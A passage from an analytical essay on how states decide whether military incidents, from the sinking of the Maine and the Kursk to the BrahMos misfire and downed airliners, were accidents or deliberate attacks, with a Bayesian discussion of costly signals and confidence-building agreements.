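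The naval court's finding that a mine had sunk the Maine mattered even to people who did not think Madrid had ordered an attack. In his message to Congress on 11 April 1898, McKinley noted that the court had not fixed responsibility, but he argued that an external explosion, whoever had caused it, proved that Spain could not keep a visiting American ship safe in Havana. He could not have made that argument if the court had blamed an accident on board.

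On 20 April, Congress passed a resolution that demanded Spain's withdrawal from Cuba and directed the president to use force. The resolution described "abhorrent conditions" on the island as culminating in the destruction of the battleship. The House approved it by 311 to 6, but the Senate by only 42 to 35. Many senators voted against the final text because it no longer recognised the rebels' republic. A few days earlier, the Senate had passed a stronger version that included this recognition by 67 to 21. The close final vote is therefore weaker evidence of hidden reluctance to fight than Silbey suggests.

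Many historians now put less weight on the explosion as a cause of the war. *Maine, U.S.S., Sinking of the*, an encyclopedia article, argues that the two countries were already heading for conflict over Cuba. Another, *Maine, Sinking of the USS*, points out that McKinley kept trying to avoid war for a month after the court's verdict. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine* calls the loss a catalyst that hastened the diplomatic impasse and rallied opinion behind intervention. Rickover thought there was a slim chance that a different verdict would have prevented the war.

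The explosion of the *Maine* seems to have been a catalyst for the war. If the ship had sailed home safely, the Cuban rebellion and the pressure on McKinley to end it would have continued, but war in April 1898 is hard to imagine. Spain might have conceded more if it had had a few more months, or the war might only have been delayed.

### K-129 and the submarine with a damaged periscope

K-129, a Soviet submarine armed with three nuclear missiles, disappeared in the North Pacific in March 1968 with 98 men on board. Divers had been able to reach the *Maine*, but the Soviet navy searched for K-129 and could not find it. On 17 March the American nuclear submarine *Swordfish* arrived at Yokosuka, Japan, with a damaged periscope, and some Soviet officers came to believe that it had collided with K-129.

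The dates allowed for a collision. American recordings put the loss on 11 March, about 1,900 nautical miles from Yokosuka, and the *Swordfish* could easily have covered that distance in six days at about 13 knots. The US Navy said that the *Swordfish* had hit ice in the Sea of Japan earlier in the month. That would explain its damaged periscope at least as well, and the damage was surprisingly light for a collision violent enough to sink another submarine of roughly the same size.

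In 1993 the American diplomat Malcolm Toon told Russian members of a joint commission on missing servicemen that naval intelligence had searched the logs of American submarines and found that none had been within 300 nautical miles of K-129 when it sank. Lying about something so specific would have been risky, because a sailor could have come forward to contradict it. But the Russians could not inspect the logs themselves.

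The sound recordings are better evidence. American underwater microphones recorded the sounds of the loss, and the US Navy used the recordings to find the wreck about three miles down. Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustic analyst, interprets the sounds as two missile engines burning inside their closed launch tubes, about six minutes apart. If he is right, the missiles destroyed the submarine, though he is not certain why they ignited. Other writers have suggested an explosion of battery gas or flooding through the snorkel, the tube that supplies air to a diesel submarine's engines.

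Washington kept nearly all of this secret. In 1974 the CIA lifted part of K-129 from the seabed with a ship supposedly there to mine minerals, and buried six of the crew at sea. It gave Russia a film of the burial only in 1992. The Soviet officers who suspected the *Swordfish* were probably wrong about the collision, but for more than two decades they could point to a missing submarine, a damaged American one and an American government that plainly knew more than it admitted.

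### The *Scorpion* and the theory of Soviet revenge

The American nuclear submarine *Scorpion* sank with 99 men on board south-west of the Azores on 22 May 1968, ten weeks after the Soviet submarine K-129. Some American writers have connected the two losses. In *Scorpion Down* (2007), the journalist Ed Offley argued that the Soviets torpedoed the *Scorpion* in revenge for K-129 and that both governments then agreed to conceal the attack.

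The theory has some facts behind it. The Soviets had a possible motive, because the *Scorpion* had been sent to watch a group of their ships in the Atlantic. They may also have been able to find the submarine by reading some American naval messages, since North Korea had captured the spy ship *Pueblo* with its code machines in January and an American sailor, John Walker, was selling Moscow the keys.

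The physical evidence does not support an attack. Microphones on both sides of the Atlantic recorded one sound and then, about a minute and a half later, a series of others as water pressure crushed the hull. Searchers used these recordings to find the wreck that October, nearly two miles down. Navy specialists who studied photographs of the wreck found no sign that a torpedo had exploded against the hull. Robert Price, who later re-examined the *Maine* for Rickover, helped analyse the data.

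The Navy's court of inquiry could not establish why the *Scorpion* sank. It considered an accident with one of the submarine's own torpedoes, while later analysts paid more attention to a battery explosion. The court also looked for the precautions that Soviet forces would probably have taken if their leaders had decided to sink an American submarine, and found none. This is evidence against a planned attack, because a state that plans one usually prepares for retaliation. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a Soviet captain fired without orders, but that would have been an unauthorised act rather than a government's revenge.

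The revenge theory also requires four things to have happened. Soviet leaders would have had to decide that the Americans had sunk K-129, order a reprisal and find a submarine in the open ocean, all within ten weeks. Both navies would then have had to keep the secret for decades. Even if each step had a generous 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be less than 1%. An accident on board requires only one serious failure, as when the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive in 1963.

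### The *Kursk* and the missing NATO submarine

The Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea during an exercise on 12 August 2000, killing all 118 men on board. Within days senior Russian officials suggested that a foreign submarine had collided with it. They included Ilya Klebanov, the deputy prime minister in charge of the government's investigation, and Admiral Vyacheslav Popov, the commander of the Northern Fleet.

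It was reasonable at first to suspect that the *Kursk* had collided with an American submarine. American submarines regularly watched Russian exercises from close by and sometimes hit the vessels they were following. The *Baton Rouge* collided with a Russian submarine near Murmansk in February 1992, and the *Grayling* hit another in the Barents Sea in March 1993. Two American submarines were in the area when the *Kursk* sank, and one of them, the *Memphis*, called at a Norwegian port about a week later. But all four submarines in the earlier collisions got home, which was evidence that submarines usually survive collisions.

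Seismic stations soon provided much better evidence. They recorded two events 135 seconds apart, the second as powerful as several tonnes of TNT. A 7,000-tonne submarine travelling at 10 knots carries about as much energy as 20 kilograms of TNT, so a collision alone could not have caused the second event. The signals also contained the pulse of a gas bubble expanding and collapsing under water, which happens after an explosion but not a collision.

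That left the possibility that a collision had set off one of the *Kursk*'s own weapons. Salvage crews raised most of the wreck in October 2001, and in July 2002 Russia's prosecutor-general, Vladimir Ustinov, announced that the cause was a practice torpedo whose hydrogen peroxide fuel had leaked and exploded. About two minutes later, the fire had set off the warheads of other torpedoes. This explains both events and the gap between them. A torpedo with the same kind of fuel had also sunk the British submarine *Sidon* in 1955.

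Nobody has produced wreckage from a second submarine. The *Memphis* weighed less than half as much as the *Kursk*, and a collision hard enough to crush a torpedo inside the *Kursk* would probably have crippled the *Memphis*.

Popov was still not persuaded in 2021, when he told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that a NATO submarine had collided with the *Kursk*. He said he was 90% sure which submarine it was but lacked the proof to name it. He may well believe this, but after two decades he offered no evidence that could outweigh the seismic records. A collision would also make the disaster much less the fault of the fleet he commanded. He lost that command in December 2001, when President Vladimir Putin removed or demoted several of the fleet's senior officers.

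### Who gains from blaming an outsider

Attributing a loss to an attack makes victims of people who would otherwise face awkward questions about how the vessel was designed, loaded and checked. Sigsbee, the Maine's captain, attended the court of inquiry's sessions and questioned witnesses, even though his career might have ended if the court had blamed his crew. The court cleared everyone on board of negligence. The Navy also had a new steel fleet to defend before Congress. Fahey writes that Roosevelt attacked the accident theory as taking "the Spanish side" and feared that it would discredit further shipbuilding.

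These motives do not prove that anyone lied. People who would be harmed by one conclusion often examine the alternative less carefully, and the setting can affect them too. Rickover doubted that an inquiry would have blamed a mine if the *Maine* had blown up with the same damage in an American or friendly port. In a roughly comparable case, the magazines of the French battleship *Iéna* exploded in a French port in 1907, when international relations were calm. The French investigation, which Rickover judged exceptionally thorough, found that the explosion was an accident. Suspecting Spain was not unreasonable, since an attack was more likely in Havana than in New York, but that suspicion was a reason to examine the wreck more carefully.

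Blaming an outsider can also appeal to people with no career at stake. Families can blame an enemy instead of a leaking torpedo, and authors have a better story to tell.

These theories persist because secrecy hides the evidence that could refute them. Navies do not want rivals to know where their submarines go or how well their microphones work, so they withhold patrol logs and recordings whether or not they have done anything wrong. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence of guilt, but it leaves an innocent navy with little to offer except its word. When a secret comes out, as the salvage of K-129 did, people reasonably wonder what else the government has concealed.

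A believer can go further and treat the lack of evidence as proof of a cover-up. Then no discovery counts against the theory, because the believer can call any released document a forgery and find any missing one suspicious. The seismic records of the *Kursk* explosions are harder to dismiss, because stations in several countries made them and neither the Russian nor the American navy could have kept them secret.

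## When a claim that an incident was an accident is believed

An innocent government's claim that an incident was an accident is weak evidence by itself, because a government that had ordered an attack and wanted to escape the consequences would say the same thing.

Bayes' rule shows how little an unsupported claim of an accident should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% chance that an incident was deliberate, and believes that 95% of states that had a real accident would say so, while 80% of states that had attacked on purpose would say the same. The claim then multiplies the odds of a deliberate act by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 46%.

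Opening the evidence to foreign inspectors is far more persuasive. If 60% of honest states would do it and only 5% of lying ones, doing so divides the odds that the act was deliberate by 12, and the probability falls to about 8%. Political scientists call such a step a costly signal, meaning one that an honest state can accept and a lying one would avoid.

| What the state does | If the observer starts at 50% | If the observer starts at 90% |
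|---|---|---|
| Calls it an accident | 46% | 88% |
| Does not call it an accident | 80% | 97% |
| Opens its evidence | 8% | 43% |
| Refuses to open its evidence | 70% | 96% |

These percentages are invented, but they help explain why governments keep claiming that incidents were accidents, even though hardly anyone is persuaded. An innocent state that didn't make this claim would look much worse. The percentages also show how hard it is to convince an observer who is already nearly sure of an attack, since even open evidence leaves that observer at 43%.

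### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It was unarmed and hurt nobody. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, Pakistani radar detected the missile less than seven minutes before it hit the ground, and it spent nearly four of those minutes in Pakistani airspace. The article first called the incident almost certainly the first time that one nuclear-armed state had accidentally launched a missile at another, then added that a stray Soviet missile had landed in China in 1986.

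Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss, according to Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). Pakistan also reportedly grounded all aircraft for almost six hours and kept frontline bases on alert until 14 March. India did not use the direct hotline between the two armies' top commanders. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India did not say until the next day that a "technical malfunction" during maintenance had caused the launch.

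India's claim of an accident cannot explain why Pakistan did not shoot back, because Pakistan had made that decision before India said anything. Pakistan based it on a single missile that had not exploded or hit an important target, and on the absence of a crisis. A senior Pakistani official told the analysts Riaz Khokhar and Asma Khalid that Pakistan held back because there was no crisis, and that it would be unlikely to do so during one. Khokhar and Khalid report, in an article republished by the Islamabad think tank CISS, that many Pakistani experts nevertheless thought India had fired on purpose to see how Pakistan would react.

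Khokhar and Khalid thought the crew had probably fired without permission, since somebody must have removed the missile's locks and used its launch codes. But the Indian Air Force later told a court that a convoy commander had failed to make sure the missiles' combat connectors were unplugged from a junction box before an inspection, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. Kazmi, a Pakistani sceptic, quotes a further finding that the crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching".

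That finding does not explain why the commander went ahead. He may have been running a drill and believed that the missile could not fire, or he may have meant to fire it. Only a deliberate launch would be an unauthorised act, and neither explanation would mean that New Delhi had ordered an attack.

### Speed

A quick explanation is weak evidence that an incident was an accident, because a state planning an attack can prepare its excuse beforehand. An honest government first has to find out what its own forces have done, and its early statements are often wrong. India, for example, soon changed its explanation from "technical malfunction" to "human error".

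The better reason to explain an accident quickly is that the other side is deciding how to respond. India could have told Pakistan within minutes that nobody had ordered the launch and that no more missiles were coming, even before it knew the cause. Governments hesitate partly because they don't want to admit something they may later be able to deny, and partly because the officers who know most are often the ones likely to be blamed.

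### Admission against interest

An embarrassing admission is better evidence that an incident was an accident if the state could have got away with denying its role. Iran could not have kept up a denial for long after its Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just attacked American positions in Iraq and expected a counterstrike.

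Global News reports that Iran denied shooting down the airliner until video evidence surfaced. Canada had also confronted Iran with Canadian intelligence on 9 January. Two days later, Iran's General Staff said its forces had fired unintentionally because of human error. By then, a government that had fired deliberately would probably have said the same, so the confession established that the missiles were Iran's but gave little evidence that the shooting was an accident. The earlier denial is also weak evidence that it was deliberate, because governments lie to hide incompetence too.

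Russia took much longer to admit its part in the loss of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243. On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences hit the plane over Chechnya, where it had been trying to land at Grozny. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (Mutalov, 2026) describes how Russia denied the attack and its aviation agency blamed a bird strike. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, for the fact that the "tragic incident" had happened in Russian airspace. He said that air defences had been repelling Ukrainian drones at the time but did not say that they had hit the plane (Fortune, 2024).

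Aliyev said publicly that he was not accusing Russia of doing it intentionally, but he objected to the denial. Fortune reported the next day that he had demanded an apology, an admission of guilt, punishment of those responsible and compensation. The dispute badly damaged relations between two friendly countries even though neither leader claimed that the attack was deliberate.

Putin formally apologised in October 2025, and Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement in April 2026. Their *Joint Statement* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system". That phrase could describe a malfunction or a crew mistaking the airliner for a drone.

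The Azerbaijani news site Minval had offered a more damaging account in July 2025. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025) summarises an anonymous letter that the site received along with audio clips and a statement allegedly signed by a Russian air-defence captain. According to the letter, he had authorised the strike on direct orders from the defence ministry. Even if the material is genuine, an order to fire does not show that anyone in Moscow knew the target was an airliner. Soviet officers also fired on Flight 007 under orders.

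India first blamed a "technical malfunction" and later "human error". The second explanation may well be true, and it seems more credible because it embarrassed the air force. But it also suited India better than the first, since a careless crew was less likely than a faulty missile to put off buyers. The Federation of American Scientists noted that India had agreed in January 2022 to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million.

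### Shared data and joint inquiries

Physical evidence limits what a state can deny. Flight 8243 crashed in Kazakhstan, beyond Russia's control, and Aliyev could point to holes in the fuselage within days. PS752 crashed near Tehran, and the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reports that Iran bulldozed the site before investigators arrived. But wreckage cannot show what a missile operator believed. To establish that, outsiders need radar recordings, orders and interviews, which the state that fired usually controls.

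Canada's investigators had classified intelligence that made up for some of what Iran withheld. They concluded that the operator had probably misaligned his launcher's direction system. An error of 105 degrees would have made the airliner appear to be coming from Iraq, to the south-west, when it was coming from the airport to the south-east. The investigators called Iran's account evasive and blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open. But they knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that the operator had fired without approval. Scherer (2021) quotes their finding of "no evidence" that Iranian officials had ordered the attack or that it was premeditated.

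This is probably the best support for Iran's claim. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was pressing Iran for reparations, so it had no reason to be generous.

A month earlier, the Ontario Superior Court of Justice had reached the opposite conclusion in *Zarei v Iran* (2021), finding on the balance of probabilities that the attack was intentional. Iran did not appear, and the judge relied mainly on two experts for the victims' families. The experts argued that a system with so many safeguards could not have fired two missiles by mistake. But the second missile is weak evidence of intent, because an operator who thought a cruise missile was approaching, and saw it still flying 30 seconds after his first shot, would probably fire again.

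The judge also cited official reports that had found Iran's explanation unsubstantiated. Those findings are a good reason to doubt the explanation, but they do not prove that the attack was deliberate. *Noble Cause, Terrible Reasoning*, a legal commentary, objects that the judgment never identified the elements of the offence or tested the evidence against them. By keeping its records closed, Iran left the court with only the families' evidence about what its operator had known, and other states that withhold their records run the same risk.

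India had a better reason for secrecy. It did not court-martial its officers, and according to Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*, the government told a court that a trial was "inexpedient", partly because other countries wanted to know practical details of the firing. According to the Pakistani Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), Pakistan had asked what type of missile it was, what path it flew, whether it had a self-destruct mechanism, why India had not called at once, and whether "rogue elements" had been in charge of it. Pakistan also demanded a joint inquiry, but India never agreed to one.

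That concern was plausible. Indian defence sources had said that the missile followed the path it would have taken in a war, so an inquiry could have shown Pakistan how India planned to attack it. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India must accept a joint inquiry if it had nothing to hide. But India had something to hide whether or not the launch was an accident. Suppose only 10% of honest states and 5% of lying ones would open evidence this sensitive. A refusal then raises the probability of a deliberate act only from 50% to about 51%, compared with 70% in the earlier example.

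One compromise is to let neutral investigators see secret material and publish only their conclusions. Under the usual rules for air accidents, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, so the country that shot down PS752 also led the investigation into the crash. In March 2026 ICAO's council adopted an amendment meant to deal with such conflicts of interest, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, a chronology by the victims' families. It is not yet clear whether a state that has shot down an airliner will hand over its military records.

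### Punishment

Kadidal reports in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* that India dismissed three air force officers in August 2022 after an inquiry blamed the launch on departures from standard procedure. Pakistan called the punishments inadequate. Punishing junior officers by itself is weak evidence of an accident, since a government that had ordered an attack might punish a few of them to hide it. In Canada's report on PS752, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau likewise warned against letting senior Iranian officials hide behind "low-ranking scapegoats".

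The aftermath of the dismissals is better evidence. One of the three officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, sued to get his job back. If he had been following orders from above, saying so would have been an excellent defence, but according to the government, he tried to shift the blame to other officers. Secrecy may have kept part of his case out of the newspapers, but a government that had secretly ordered the launch would have taken a big risk by sacking people who knew about it and had a reason to talk.

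The Wire reports that a government lawyer opposing Sharma's lawsuit told the judges that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war". India had said nothing so alarming to Pakistan. However, the lawyer had a motive for stressing the danger, because it helped justify Sharma's dismissal.

States often avoid punishing anyone because they want their forces to be willing to shoot in a real emergency, and because a trial may reveal who wrote the orders. Azerbaijan gave up its demand for punishment when it settled with Russia over the plane downed by Russian air defences. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* reports that Azerbaijan's other demands had effectively been met and that experts thought the outcome reflected the balance of power between the two countries. The official investigation in Kazakhstan was still unfinished when they settled, according to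 OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

### Compensation

A payment to victims is weak evidence of whether an attack was deliberate. The sum is usually small for a state, and a government that attacked deliberately may be as keen to end the matter as one that made a mistake. The United States paid compensation for Flight 655 in 1996, but this did not persuade Iran that the shootdown was an accident. According to The Kyiv Independent, Russia and Azerbaijan did not disclose what Russia would pay for Flight 8243, so outsiders cannot judge how costly the payment would be for Russia.

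States resist accepting legal responsibility even when they admit the facts, because accepting it has heavier consequences. In its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), Iran says that its forces shot down PS752 in error but insists that it did not break international law. It complains that Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom wanted it to acknowledge a breach before they would negotiate. The ICAO Council rejected Iran's preliminary objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice. An innocent state could reasonably fear that an early apology would be used as evidence against it in such a case.

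### A stand-down of forces

After the BrahMos launch, Indian air force officials shut down the missile systems to prevent further launches, according to Bloomberg News. Standing down like this suggests that no second attack is coming, which is what the other side most needs to know in the first hour. It does not prove that the first launch was an accident, because a state could fire one missile on purpose and then stop.

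India got little benefit from making its missiles safe because it did not call Pakistan. Pakistani officers did not know what the Indian crews were doing and were preparing a missile of their own. Even a call would have needed supporting evidence, such as launchers left in the open where satellites could see them. The main reason for refusing to stand down is also strongest just after a state has accidentally fired a missile at a rival, because it has to expect retaliation and disarming would leave it more exposed.

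### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, 21 drones entered Polish airspace, mostly from Belarus. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones could not fly that far, although the debris was Russian. The claim of an accident came from Belarus, whose chief of general staff said that Russian and Ukrainian jamming had sent the drones astray.

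An accident was technically possible. Many of the drones were Gerberas, a cheap type that Russia often uses as decoys. Meduza reports that they often veer off course, and contrasts them with Russian drones that have antennas designed to resist jamming. Gerberas had strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia before, but never in such numbers. According to United24 Media, Belarus also said that exchanging radar data with Poland that night had helped Polish aircraft take off in time. That would be odd behaviour for a partner in a secret test of Polish defences, though Russia may not have told Belarus what it was doing.

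Poland's deputy foreign minister told the UN Security Council that 19 violations of Polish airspace by drones over seven hours could not be accidental (Sydorenko, 2025). His argument is strong if each drone had to go astray separately, but weaker if the same jamming diverted many of them. Ukraine jams drones regularly, however, and nothing like this had happened before.

Other evidence is also ambiguous. A Ukrainian outlet reported that Russian drones shot down in Ukraine as early as July carried Polish SIM cards. This suggests somebody expected drones to come within range of Polish phone networks, but these were different drones from those that crossed the border. In November a Polish general said that several of the drones that crossed had carried explosives, according to United24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat*. The explosives made the incident more dangerous, but they don't help show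 that it was deliberate, because drones headed for targets in Ukraine would have carried them too.

Governments disagreed about whether Russian drones had entered Poland deliberately. Poland's foreign minister said the Kremlin wanted to test NATO, while President Donald Trump said it could have been a mistake, according to Chronicle.lu. Many of the experts interviewed in *With Drones Over Poland, Russia Carries Out Boldest Test of Western Defenses* (Tenisheva, 2025) also thought it might be a deliberate test. The scale of the incursion makes a test more likely than a mass navigation failure, but Russia may instead have sent the drones close to the border without caring whether some crossed it.

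Russia took none of the steps that might have supported an accident claim, such as giving Poland the planned routes to compare with any data that survived in the wreckage. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia had intended it, and the alliance strengthened its air defences in the east. That response made sense whether the incursion was deliberate or accidental, so NATO did not have to settle that question first.

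Nor have accident claims become easier to check in 2026, since the Pentagon has kept its findings on the Minab school strike to itself.

### The hotline and the agreements of 1971 and 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to arrange some of these steps in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 their messages had taken hours to arrive, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. Each side had to keep its end working at all times and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The agreement did not require either side to send anything.

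An agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war went further. It requires each country to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The country whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also notify the other of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory towards the other country.

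The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 deals with everyday behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. Aircraft must be cautious when approaching ships. The two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to discuss complaints.

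There is some evidence that these arrangements help. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that aircraft taking off from American carriers were going to help the ship. It is easy to lie in such a message, but Soviet ships nearby could watch where the aircraft went. In October 1986, there was an explosion in a missile tube on the Soviet submarine K-219 near Bermuda. The next day, Moscow told Washington that there was no danger of a launch or a nuclear explosion.

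The record of the 1972 agreement is the easiest to measure. By the figures usually quoted, serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s probably explain part of the decline, but relations were bad again by the early 1980s and the old level of harassment did not return. The agreement could not prevent deliberate acts, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. It also has no rules for submerged submarines operating near each other, and they continued to collide.

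Rules like these can make later events easier to interpret. If warships no longer routinely aim their guns at each other, a captain who sees another ship do so has stronger evidence of hostile intent than he would have had in 1968. A duty to report accidents works similarly. If honest states nearly always call within an hour, a state that stays silent looks guilty, so an innocent state has a strong reason to call.

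India and Pakistan have weaker agreements. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, cites a 2005 agreement that requires at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. A 2007 agreement on accidents covers only nuclear weapons.

India would now find it harder to convince Pakistan that a BrahMos launch was an accident. In May 2025 India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan during a four-day conflict, the first time it had used cruise missiles against the country, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*. Pakistani officers who saw a single BrahMos crossing the border would know that India had attacked their country with the missile before, and neither the 2005 nor the 2007 agreement would require India to tell them if the launch was a mistake.

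## How often a misread accident has led to the use of force

Most governments that suspected an attack have not responded with force. Pakistan, for example, prepared a missile after the BrahMos crash in 2022 but did not fire it. The clearest exception is the American bombing of North Vietnam after the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

The American destroyer *Maddox* was collecting signals intelligence off North Vietnam while South Vietnamese commandos raided the same coast under a separate American-run programme. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats that attack as beyond doubt. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but he sent a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, and both crews had good reason to expect another attack.

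*Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a secret study by the National Security Agency (NSA) historian Robert Hanyok that the agency released in 2005, uses intercepted messages to reconstruct what happened next. On 4 August an American listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, picked up a message about preparing boats for "military operations" and warned the destroyers that an attack was imminent. But the message named no target, the Vietnamese phrase could also mean a voyage, and the boats were salvaging two vessels damaged on 2 August. Analysts at a post in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling, but they gave their report a lower priority and sent it about two hours after the shooting had stopped.

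That night, radar contacts appeared from all directions, lasted a few sweeps and vanished. One contact, more than 6,000 yards from the *Maddox*, seemed to turn away, and officers took this as a sign that it had launched a torpedo, although North Vietnamese boats were supposed to get within 1,000 yards before firing. The destroyers began swerving to avoid torpedoes. Each time the *Maddox* turned, its rudder reflected the noise of its own propellers, which sounded on sonar like another torpedo. The crews thought they had dodged more than two dozen torpedoes. The *Turner Joy* fired over 300 rounds, though its own sonar never detected a torpedo, and pilots overhead saw no boats.

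Within an hour after the shooting ended, the commander at the scene, Captain John Herrick, reported "many doubts" and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning. Johnson approved air strikes within three hours. About half an hour after that, the NSA issued a translation in which the North Vietnamese seemed to report shooting down two planes and losing two ships. The translation supplied two of the five pieces of evidence that convinced Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

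Hanyok found that the translation had combined two separate messages. In the Philippine post's version, one mentioned the loss of two comrades, not two ships, and probably concerned the fighting on 2 August. The other probably described American flares. The analysts had been unsure which day the intercept was about. They chose the day it was sent, because the North Vietnamese had sent it while the destroyers were firing, a decision Hanyok calls a mental coin toss. He also calculated that boats from the nearest possible bases would have had to exceed their top speed by at least 40% to reach the place where radar first showed them.

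American aircraft took off to bomb North Vietnamese naval bases about eight and a half hours after Johnson approved the strikes. On 7 August Congress passed a resolution authorising him to take "all necessary measures" against further aggression. Johnson later cited the resolution as authority for the huge escalation of 1965 (Moïse, *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, 2019).

### Mistake or pretext

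The destroyers' crews were almost certainly sincere in reporting an attack. Moïse writes that nearly everyone aboard believed they were under attack, and a review on HistoryNet welcomes his conclusion that it was a mistake rather than a plot to widen the war. Prados (2004) says in *40th Anniversary of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* that the administration used the incident as a pretext for the resolution. Both claims can be true. Officials had drafted a similar resolution in June, and Johnson had put it aside to look moderate before the November election.

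Johnson's own beliefs are harder to determine. According to Hanyok, NSA staff left nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts out of their reports, including those showing that the North Vietnamese navy was salvaging boats. He thinks they wanted to support the Navy's claim, but he does not call this a conspiracy. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a rebuttal by the agency's policy director, found his case that the attack never happened convincing but disputed other parts of his study. Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). NSA's reporting may have misled Johnson, but he had approved the strikes before the misleading translation existed. Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, recalled that officials had orders to give the facts without commenting on the quality of the evidence. Johnson and his advisers probably believed the attack was real and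 had little wish to test that belief.

Almost the same thing happened six weeks later, on 18 September, when two other destroyers fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts in the gulf and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for debris while they prepared retaliatory strikes. The searchers found nothing, not even an oil slick, and Johnson did not order the strikes. His decision suggests that he was not looking for just any excuse to bomb. It is weaker evidence about whether he had wanted a pretext for the resolution, because he already had the resolution by September.

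The imaginary battle led to air strikes, but its role in causing the wider war is less clear, because sustained bombing began only after a real communist attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965. Like the explosion of the *Maine*, the imaginary battle probably hastened a war that was already likely.

### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a wave of Russian missile strikes on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, immediately called it a Russian attack (Yerepouni News, 2022). That was a reasonable first guess. If he had been right, NATO would have had to decide whether Russia had attacked one of its members.

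The guess lasted about a day. SBS's *Deadly missile that hit Poland likely came from Ukraine's air defences* reports that President Joe Biden cast doubt on it because of the missile's trajectory. ERR News' *NATO, Poland* says the missile was probably an S-300, a Soviet-designed type that both Russia and Ukraine use. On 16 November NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused the explosion, and that there was no sign of a deliberate attack or that Russia was preparing to attack the alliance. DW's *Ukraine updates* reports that Zelensky was not yet persuaded and asked for access to the site and to his partners' data.

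Waiting carried little risk for NATO, since no more missiles were landing in Poland and the alliance was already watching the area closely. A mistaken reprisal could have started a war with Russia. But this was a fairly mild test of restraint, because the evidence cleared Russia before any ally had committed to a response. A stray Russian missile that killed 200 people would have been much harder to deal with.

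### The argument that wars are chosen

Many historians and political scientists doubt that accidents start wars. *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) starts from a passage by the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey: "No wars are unintended or 'accidental'." Blainey accepts that leaders often misjudge how long and bloody a war will be. Hal Brands, an American historian, finds it hard to name a major war that nobody wanted.

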